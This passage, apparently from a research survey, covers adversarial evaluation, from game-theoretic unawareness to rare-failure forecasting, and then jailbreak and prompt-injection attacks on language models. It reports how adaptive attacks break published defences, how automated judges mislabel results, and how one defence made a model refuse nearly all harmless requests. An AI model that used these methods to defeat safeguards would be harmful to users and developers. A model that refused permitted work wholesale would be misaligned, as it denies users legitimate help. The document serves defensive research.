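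NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, so the one an evaluator needs to solve may still be manageable. *Contested Logistics* writes the best response as an integer program of moderate size, and standard solvers handle such programs well in many applications. Even if a solver runs out of time, it can usually bound how much better the best plan could be than the one it found, which a trained exploiter never does.

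Some tasks don't need a best response. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games* (2024) computes equilibria using an auxiliary game in which best responses are NP-hard to find, but a "good enough" response is easy to find and sufficient. This does not help with worst-case evaluation, because a good-enough attack gives only a lower bound on the worst case.

### Options that nobody can list

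Standard game theory assumes that all the players know every available move. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, player A can stop, which gives both players 1, or continue. If A continues, B chooses between an outcome that gives A 2 and B 3, and one that gives A 0 and B 2. In one equilibrium, A continues and B chooses the first outcome. But if A doesn't know that B has this option, A expects 0 from continuing and stops.

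A can also be wrong about what B knows. If A knows all the moves but assigns probability p to B being unaware of the better one, continuing is worth 2(1 − p) to A, so A stops whenever p is above ½.

Halpern and Rêgo represent such situations as a collection of games, one for each view of the situation that a player might hold. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response within the game that player believes it is playing. They prove that such an equilibrium always exists, but this doesn't imply safety, because a player can be in equilibrium while badly wrong about the game.

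Feinberg (2020), in *Games with Unawareness*, shows how costly a mistaken belief about an opponent's awareness can be. Alice chooses a row, Bob chooses a column, and each cell gives Alice's payoff first:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0, 2 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **a2** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **a3** | 1, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |

Alice believes that Bob doesn't know about a3. She thinks he sees a game with only the top two rows, where the equilibrium that is best for both players is a1 and b2. She therefore expects him to play b2, and plays a3 to get 4. Bob knows about a3 and knows she thinks it is secret, so he plays b3 and she gets 0. A developer who relies on attackers not knowing about some feature of a system is in Alice's position.

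Alice could have avoided the problem by playing her security strategy, a2, which earns 2 whatever Bob knows and whichever of his three listed actions he plays. That guarantee holds only if the list is complete, because a2 could earn any payoff against a fourth action.

Evaluators who suspect that their list of strategies is incomplete can add a placeholder for an unknown move. Halpern and Rêgo call this a virtual move, and the player who adds it also estimates what would follow, much as a chess program estimates the value of positions beyond the end of its search. On a worst-case measure with payoffs from −1 to 1, every system scores −1 if the evaluator allows the unknown move to be as bad as possible. Any higher score depends on the evaluator's guess about that move.

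Searching for unlisted moves may or may not work, depending on how the chance of discovery changes over time. An attacker who faces a frozen system is in a Markov decision process, and Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, add an "explore" action to such a process, which sometimes reveals a new action. In their example, exactly one useful action is missing, and the t-th attempt finds it with probability 1/(t + 1)², given that earlier attempts have failed. Then

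probability that t attempts all fail = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

In this example, ten attempts find the action 45% of the time, and no number of further attempts can raise this above 50%. In general, if the discovery probabilities are all below 1 and add up to a finite total, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal play. If the total grows without limit, as it does when every attempt has the same chance of success, a suitable algorithm eventually achieves near-optimal play, though it may take exponentially long.

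An evaluator rarely knows which situation applies, and a long run of failures looks the same in both. Suppose an evaluator starts with a one-half probability that an undiscovered exploit exists. With the shrinking probabilities above, even an endless failed search would lower that probability only to one third.

### The wrong game

The rules that an evaluator writes down can also be wrong, in which case an exact best response is calculated for a different game from the one being played. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, tests a case in which the adversary can remove some of a player's legal actions before the player chooses, for example by disabling part of a machine or blocking access to software. The player doesn't know about the adversary and sees only the remaining actions.

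The games were versions of Leduc hold'em with more and more cards. The player learned by self-play with DQN, first under the normal rules and then with actions missing, while the adversary learned which action to remove in each situation. The table gives the player's average result per hand:

| Player's information sets | All actions available | Random removal | Learned removal |
|---|---|---|---|
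| About 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

The learned adversary did more damage than random removal even when both affected the same number of information sets. In that comparison, which Kujur ran in standard Leduc with a simpler learner, the player scored −2.32 under learned removal and −1.03 under random removal. Further training with the actions missing did not help the player recover. Training against random removals reduced the loss modestly, from 2.45 to 1.82, and another defence based on random removals did not help.

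Methods such as counterfactual regret minimisation assume a fixed game tree, so low exploitability in the original game gives no protection here. But the −3.00 may partly reflect poor play in the reduced game, not just the loss of those actions, because the player was an ordinary learner. Solving the reduced game exactly would separate the two effects.

Kujur also compared removal with an adversary that overrides the player's choice by substituting another legal action. In Kuhn poker, the player scored −1.01 under removal and −0.24 under overriding. Kuhn poker has only two actions at each decision, so an adversary that could always choose the substitute could force the same moves as removal does. The gap may therefore reflect what the overriding adversary learned more than what it could have done. The removal adversary wasn't optimal either. When it could affect four of the six information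 sets, the player scored −0.28 against it, compared with −0.41 against random removal.

All these games have at most five actions per decision, so the size of the effect may be different in more complex settings. Even there, once somebody notices that an adversary can remove actions, the evaluator can correct the evaluation by adding removal to the adversary's moves and analysing the larger game in the usual way.

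### Ten thousand failed attacks

Suppose an evaluator draws 10,000 attacks independently from a fixed distribution, and all of them fail. If each had succeeded with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)^10,000. This falls below 5% once p exceeds

1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

So with 95% confidence, the chance that another random draw succeeds is at most about 0.03%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives almost the same answer. The bound is weaker than it sounds even for random attacks, because if the true rate were 0.03%, another 10,000 draws would include at least one success 95% of the time.

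The bound does not cover an attacker who searches. If the system fails only when someone enters a particular nine-digit code, the 10,000 random tests have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it. But if the system's responses reveal when each digit is right, an attacker needs at most 90 attempts.

The method that Eshra and colleagues used relies on this kind of feedback. It keeps the tenth of the prompts that produced the longest responses, generates variations that are at least as bad, and repeats. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, one round of selection raised the median response from 323 tokens to 3,240. The method also keeps track of probability. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, three rounds that each kept a tenth, followed by a final round in which 33.5% of the prompts reached 20,000 tokens, gave an estimate of

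0.1³ × 0.335 = 0.0335%

This took 3,700 prompts. At that failure rate, 3,700 direct random draws would have had a 29% chance of containing no failures. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities they could check by direct sampling. The estimate also still describes random strings, and a person who writes prompts deliberately is not drawing from that distribution.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

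If an evaluator can measure how close each attack came to succeeding, a set of failures contains more information than a count of zero. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict the worst of many queries from a much smaller test. For each query, they measure the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, and convert it into a score:

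score = −log(−log p)

Jones and colleagues then draw on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, and assume that the scores have a Gumbel upper tail. In such a tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

Suppose one query in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the line implies that it will keep falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast chance of producing the behaviour is therefore about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

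Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts based on a log-normal distribution did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and were too low 72% of the time. A smaller test, which counted useful answers in repeated samples from the model, had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

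The forecast depends on very little data. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that such methods generally use only a small part of a sample, and here a test of 1,000 queries supplies ten points. The forecast also depends on the tail continuing in the same way. If one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always works, a test of 1,000 queries will miss it 98% of the time, and the fitted line will then not account for it. In real use, 50,000 queries would include at least one such query 63% of the time.

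Above all, the test queries and the later queries must come from the same distribution. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes the same assumption when it uses 1 − qⁿ to calculate the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds a risk threshold, where q is the share of queries below the threshold. Jones and colleagues say that they did not study changes in the distribution, and that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. Their largest forecasts covered three orders of magnitude, while a widely used model receives billions of queries.

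*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains a model so that its risk scores lie closer to the forecasting line. The training uses a task's score to adjust the model only when this would lower the risk on that task, so the model can't become more predictable by becoming riskier. This could make forecasts more accurate for the expected tasks, but it gives no information about the risk when an attacker chooses different tasks.

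### Success over repeated attempts

Other forecasts extrapolate from how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. On a single task with success probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. The average of this chance over many tasks can shrink much more slowly, because the hardest tasks account for most of the remaining failures. For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, the average is 1/(k + 1).

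*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves when such a curve follows a power law. The negative logarithm of the average success rate after k attempts shrinks like k^(−b) if and only if the density of tasks with single-attempt success rate p behaves like p^(b−1) near p = 0. This quantity is close to the failure rate once failures are rare. The forecast therefore depends on the tasks with the lowest success rates, and a small number of attempts reveals least about those. If 1% of the tasks are impossible for the attacker, the curve looks almost the same for the first ten attempts but never falls below 1%.

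Estimating how success rates vary across queries is better than comparing attacks on a single attempt. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) makes a few attempts per query, fits a distribution of success rates and extrapolates to many attempts. It found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as attempts increase. An attack that always works on 30% of queries and never on the rest stays at 30%, while one with a 2% chance per attempt on every query reaches 87% after 100 attempts.

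*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) checks its forecasts against 10,000 actual attempts per problem, which is a good test of the extrapolation. But all the attempts use the same method. The forecasts therefore underestimate the risk from an attacker who learns from each failure and becomes more likely to succeed on later attempts.

### Claims that remain possible

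An evaluator can still make a limited claim and state its limits, for example that five training runs of a particular algorithm, each with a specified amount of computation and set of legal actions, failed to beat a particular version of the system. Others can check that claim and try to refute it. The five runs can't establish the broader claim that the system is robust.

Developers can also limit what the opponent can do. For example, the no-limit poker bot that lost little to a best response limited to two bet sizes would be fairly safe at a table that accepted only those sizes. A program that offers ten menu choices at each of five steps has only 100,000 sequences of choices, and if it always responds to the same sequence in the same way, the developer can test them all. With 20 steps, there would be 10²⁰ sequences, which is too many to test.

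When a system's inputs can't be restricted, it may still be possible to limit the damage. If a separate system stops a trading program once it has lost £10,000 in a day, nobody has to list the ways a competitor might trick it. However, the limit will sometimes stop good trades too. This protection also depends on the limit working as described, even when prices jump before the program can sell, so an evaluator should attack the limit as well as the program.

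New exploits should change the estimate of what remains undiscovered. A successful attack raises the lower bound on exploitability, and the record of successes can be used to estimate how often new types of attack will appear. If 200 successful attacks include ten types that each appeared only once, the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, puts the chance that the next success will be of a new type at about 10/200, or 5%. This holds only while the attackers' search method and the system stay the same. Once the developer repairs the known flaws, the old failed attacks are no longer evidence about the new version, and the evaluator has to run them again.

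## Language models attacked through text

Anyone whose text a language model reads can try to make it misbehave. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get an answer that the developer trained the model to withhold. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file that the model will read while working for someone else.

Both are games against a frozen system. The attacker's strategy is a text or, in a longer conversation, a rule for what to write after each reply. The system's strategy gives a probability π(y | x) for every response y to every text x. A judge, which may be a person or a program, decides whether the attacker has succeeded. If J(x, y) is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, the best an attacker can do is

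max over x of [ sum over y of π(y | x) × J(x, y) ]

Evaluators cannot search every possible text, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of just 100 tokens. They instead report an attack success rate, usually the share of attempts that succeeded. If the judge correctly identifies which attempts succeeded, this rate is a lower bound on the maximum success rate of any text, like a trained exploiter's win rate, because the best text works at least as often as the texts evaluators tried.

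The bound can be very loose, because the average includes all the failed attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but the attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of its 37 scenarios. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who already has one of those texts therefore has about a 50% chance of success, compared with 0.5% for the average attempt on Claude Opus 4.5.

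Success rates also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) measured this using a set of attacks from an earlier competition. Models violated their policies for 20% to 60% of the targeted behaviours after a single query, and for most models the figure was close to 100% after ten queries.

### When the judge is wrong

Tests of language models usually use a classifier or another language model to determine whether an attack succeeded, whereas in poker the rules determine who won a hand. If the classifier or model counts harmless responses as successes, the measured success rate can no longer be treated as a lower bound on the success rate of the strongest possible attack.

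In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful and rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. (The paper's percentages for harmful and harmless responses are swapped.) On a balanced sample of these responses, four other judges did only slightly better than chance. The judges would probably do better on ordinary output, which includes many obvious refusals, but an attack's measured success rate depends on the flagged responses.

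The paper corrects for false alarms with the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that really are harmful:

true success rate = measured rate × precision + successes the judge missed

The last term can't be negative, so the measured rate times the precision is a valid lower bound again, apart from sampling error. The precision has to be measured on the same model and attack, because it varies a great deal across models and attacks.

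False alarms matter most for attacks that make many attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags one response in 1,000. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts then has a 63% chance of at least one apparent success. One attack in the study used up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

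Judges can also miss harmful responses, which can make a vulnerable system look safe. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested judges on 596 responses labelled by humans. Changes that left the harmful content intact reversed the verdicts of chat models acting as judges between 57% and 100% of the time. Gao recommends reporting the judge's precision and recall (the share of harmful responses it catches) on a human-labelled sample.

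Even with a perfect judge, the measured success rate depends on how success is defined. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, most attacks had to make the model take a harmful action and also leave no sign of it in the final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also met the conditions on the reply, for a success rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only about 24% of the harmful actions met those conditions, for a success rate of 0.5%. Counting every harmful action as a success would raise Claude's rate to about 2% and shrink the gap between the two models from 17-fold to about eightfold.

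### Why refusing everything must not count as robust

A system that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer. Suppose a harmful answer costs the developer 1 and refusing a harmless request also costs 1. The attacker can disguise a harmful request, or word a harmless one so that it looks harmful. The table gives the developer's average payoff against the best attack of each kind:

| System | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Worst case if only harm counts | Worst case if both count |
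|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Answers everything | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Usually tells them apart | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

A system that refuses every request gets a perfect score if only harm counts, but it does as badly as the system that answers everything once refusals of harmless requests also count as errors. The result depends on the weights. If refusing a harmless request carried a penalty of only 0.05, refusing everything would have the best worst case in the table. Evaluators should therefore report the two error rates separately so that readers can apply their own weights.

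Some defences make a model refuse almost every request. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, tested a defence called LLM-LAT on a Llama model. The defence nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

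Many developers test a defence on a fixed set of attacks that worked on earlier models. Experience with image classifiers had already shown that such tests can be misleading. The research organisation FAR.AI wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that, to its knowledge, no machine learning system that solved a non-trivial problem had ever withstood a well-resourced attack.

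Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences for language models with attacks adapted to each one. They used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search and a competition with more than 500 people. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work, gave it plenty of computing power and checked the successes by hand. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

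A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that change the model's prompt, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections, rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, which tries to detect injections, did best of the four filters, but the search still succeeded against it 71% of the time.

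The MELON defence relies partly on a hidden prompt that the attacker isn't supposed to know. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge of how it works. The lower figure would apply only while the design stayed secret.

The results also depended on the choice of exploiter. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human attackers succeeded in all of them. An evaluator who used only the search would have judged nearly a third of these cases secure. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because it combines the efforts of a large group and compares them with one program.

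Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Their success rates therefore don't distinguish a defence that fails immediately from one that fails only after days of searching, which may still stop casual attackers. They also tested the twelve defences on different benchmarks, so the success rates can't be used to rank them.

### What competitions add

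Public competitions bring in many attackers with different ideas. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on a 2025 challenge in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to violate policies. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%.

The later competition shows how a fixed test set can mislead. Dziemian and colleagues tested the attacks that succeeded on each model against all the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A test set built from those attacks would have given Opus a perfect score, although people had successfully attacked it in more than a third of its scenarios. The 44 attacks collected against Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Developers would therefore learn more from attacks on the most robust model available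 than from a larger collection of attacks on weak ones.

The competition involved OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI. The attackers knew more than most real ones would, including the exact action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That bound probably holds for attackers with less information, but one with the same information might find better texts that all 464 participants missed. Newer models have replaced most of those in the competition, so the rates describe an earlier generation.

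A low success rate among participants isn't reassuring about the worst case either. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98% solved the introductory task, but only 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. The extra layers stopped most players but would not stop an attacker who could get the solution from a player who had succeeded.

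### Training an attacker and a defender together

If fixed attacks make a poor test, they also make poor training data. Several groups have therefore trained an attacker and a defender against each other, and some use game theory to argue that the result will be safe.

Self-RedTeam, introduced by Liu and colleagues, uses a single language model as both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. The defender responds, and a classifier labels the request and the response. The defender receives a reward for avoiding harmful answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker's reward from the outcome is the negative of the defender's, so this part of the game is zero-sum. Reinforcement learning then updates the weights that both roles share.

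The accompanying theorem states that if the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every prompt is safe. Suppose the defender earns −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a refusal and up to 1 for a good answer. If the defender gave an unsafe response to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's equilibrium payoff would be −1. But the defender could earn at least 0 by refusing everything, so its strategy would not be a best response and the pair would not be an equilibrium.

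The theorem's guarantee is weaker than it seems because a useless defender can satisfy it. If the attacker sends only requests that deserve a refusal, refusing everything is a best response. In practice, the training penalises refusals of harmless requests, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a restriction on the defender's strategies. But the proof relies on the defender being able to refuse everything. The restriction removes that option, so the proof would need another strategy that is always safe.

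The proof also assumes that the response to each prompt is fixed, but language models usually sample their words at random. Suppose a model gives an unsafe response to a certain prompt 10% of the time and an excellent one otherwise. The defender's average payoff on that prompt is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so an attacker who can reduce the payoff to 0 with another prompt has no reason to use this one. The strategies can therefore be in equilibrium even though the model is sometimes unsafe.

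Most importantly, the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not prove that training reaches one, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. "Safe" also means rated safe by the classifier that assigns the rewards.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that the game between attacker and defender should not be zero-sum, because an attacker who wins whenever the defender does badly can win by making it produce gibberish. In the paper's method, AdvGame, the attacker earns reward for getting harmful requests answered and harmless ones refused. The attacker and defender are separate models, and a judge compares pairs of responses instead of scoring them individually.

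They argue that this game has a unique equilibrium, but only for policies in which the response probabilities for one prompt can change without affecting those for another. A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change that improves one response may worsen another. The equilibrium may also be unsafe. Each player is penalized for moving away from its starting model, so a harmful response that was possible at the start becomes less likely but never impossible. And because the game isn't zero-sum, an equilibrium gives no guarantee against an attacker with other aims, such as one trying to elicit gibberish.

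A developer releases a model before attackers respond to it, so a Stackelberg game is a natural way to describe their interaction. *Beyond Local vs. External* (2026) notes that researchers have modeled jailbreak prevention this way. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) uses such a game to train several cooperating models, with a leader that chooses their instructions. The method updates the leader and the followers in turn, which only approximates the equilibrium.

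### Were the final defenders tested by new attackers?

A defender's results against its training partner are weak evidence of robustness. *Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains populations of attackers and defenders for code security, notes that a defender's reward keeps rising when the attacker stops improving, so a rising reward may reflect a stalled attacker rather than real progress. The paper therefore measures progress using an outside attacker and opponents from earlier in training.

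Paulus and colleagues ran three existing attack programs, PAIR, TAP and GCG, directly against the finished models. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the attacker from AdvGame's own training in the last column:

| Model and training | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 40.9 |
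| Qwen, AdvGame | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 11.3 |
| Llama, original | 42.5 | 49.0 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 23.7 | 34.5 | 25.3 | 15.9 |
| Llama, AdvGame | 9.1 | 12.8 | 24.4 | 9.7 |

Both methods clearly helped. AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam against PAIR and TAP, but the two were about equal against GCG, whose attacks don't have to be readable. AdvGame was trained only against readable attacks. On the Llama model, some of the improvement also came with fewer answers to harmless requests. The share it answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9% on one test set, although it rose slightly on another.

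These attackers were independent of the training, but all three programs ran with their default settings, so they were not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues criticise this kind of test because it made other defences look much stronger than they were. A better test would freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it with a large budget, as researchers did with KataGo.

In the Self-RedTeam training game, the attacker writes a single prompt. Liu and colleagues also tested X-Teaming, an attack outside that strategy set because it takes several turns. It succeeded 88% of the time against the original seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and 80% of the time after Self-RedTeam training. The success rate of PAIR, which sends single prompts, fell from 30.5% to 18.5%.

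Paulus and colleagues also tested whether the attacker needs to keep learning. With an attacker that didn't learn to break the defender, the rate of harmful responses on one set of jailbreaks rose from 8.5% to 16.6%. Replacing the judge that compares pairs of responses with one that scores single responses raised the rate further, from 8.5% to 30.8%, so the choice of judge made more difference in this setting than the adaptive opponent did.

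More recent methods have similar gaps. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. Its final attacker succeeded 92.59% of the time against the original model and 49.82% against the final defender. Training nearly halved this attacker's success rate, but a new attacker might do better. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) reports separate results for attack methods that contributed to training, a method that did not, and the attacker that trained alongside the defender. This makes it easier to see whether a defence works only on familiar attacks.

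*CoDeL* (2026) tested its defender on two sets of attacks that adapt to the defence, which succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time. The first set succeeded 18.9% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, the strongest alternative. But Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against Meta-SecAlign on the benchmark from which both sets derive, though the two tests may have used different models or settings. If attacks succeed only a fifth as often as stronger ones against a known defence, their failure against a new defence is weak evidence that it is robust.

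### Does more thinking time help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them think for longer, much like giving a Go program more visits. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested how longer thinking affected the robustness of two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks.

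Some of the tasks had an unambiguous correct result, such as solving a sum despite text that tried to change the answer. On these, the attacker's success rate for a given amount of effort usually fell towards zero as the models thought for longer. For requests about misuse, extra thinking made little difference, and an automated attacker kept succeeding within a few attempts. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the judge and the models' own policies. The attacker could often find a version of a request that the policy allowed, but the judge still counted the answer as harmful. Extra thinking can help a model follow its policy, but that doesn't prevent attacks the policy allows.

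In the same study, 40 people attacked o1-preview without knowing how long it was thinking. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five thinking-time settings and 22.6 at the highest. The averages for the three middle settings were all close to 16. Each average comes from only 20 successes. If every attempt at a setting had the same chance of success, the difference between the lowest and highest settings would be about two standard errors. Thinking longer probably made the model harder to attack, but attempts at the highest setting still succeeded about half as often as those at the lowest.

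Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in twelve open models. When the limit on QwQ-32B's thinking rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions it ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, and its resistance to attempts to extract secrets rose from about 60% to 80%. The models' refusal of harmful requests hardly changed.

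The result reverses if the attacker can read the reasoning and benefits from what it contains. If each token has a one-in-10,000 chance of revealing something harmful, a 100-token chain has about a 1% chance of doing so, and a 16,000-token chain about 80%. For one model, the share of reasoning chains free of injected content fell from about 90% to below 20% over that range. The harm depends on the attacker's payoff. An attacker who wants a secret succeeds once it appears in the reasoning, while an injected instruction that appears there does no harm if the model ignores it. Hiding the reasoning is only a partial fix, because some models use tools while they think, and attackers may be able to reconstruct hidden reasoning.

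Wu and colleagues used fixed sets of attacks, so their results don't show how well an attacker could do by searching for texts that work on a model that thinks for a long time. Zaremba and colleagues included adaptive attackers, and also found that an attacker could sometimes make a model think less. A developer who measures robustness with a long thinking time should check that the model still thinks for that long under attack.

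Later evidence suggests that the benefit of extra computation varies between models. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that it helps most when a model is already robust. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks from the competition worked on Kimi K2 35% of the time without thinking and 30% with it. Most models in that competition had thinking turned off, so their results could differ with it on.

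### Language models as players

Language models can also play games with explicit payoffs, such as negotiations or the repeated prisoner's dilemma. No judge has to interpret the result, but evaluators still need an exploiter, an opponent trained to beat the model being tested. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024) trained one model to play both attacker and defender in a language game against copies of itself, but self-play results can't replace results against an exploiter. The experiment in which one copy of Gemma 2 learned to exploit another gives better evidence about robustness.

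For short games without messages, evaluators could calculate an exact best response, as they do for small card games. In a five-round game with two actions per player, a model can face only 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 histories. The Gemma learner saw only the previous pair of moves, so between updates its whole strategy consisted of five sets of probabilities, one for the opening and one for each possible pair. But if the players can send messages, as in most negotiations, every message the opponent could write creates another history, and the evaluator has to search for an exploiter instead.
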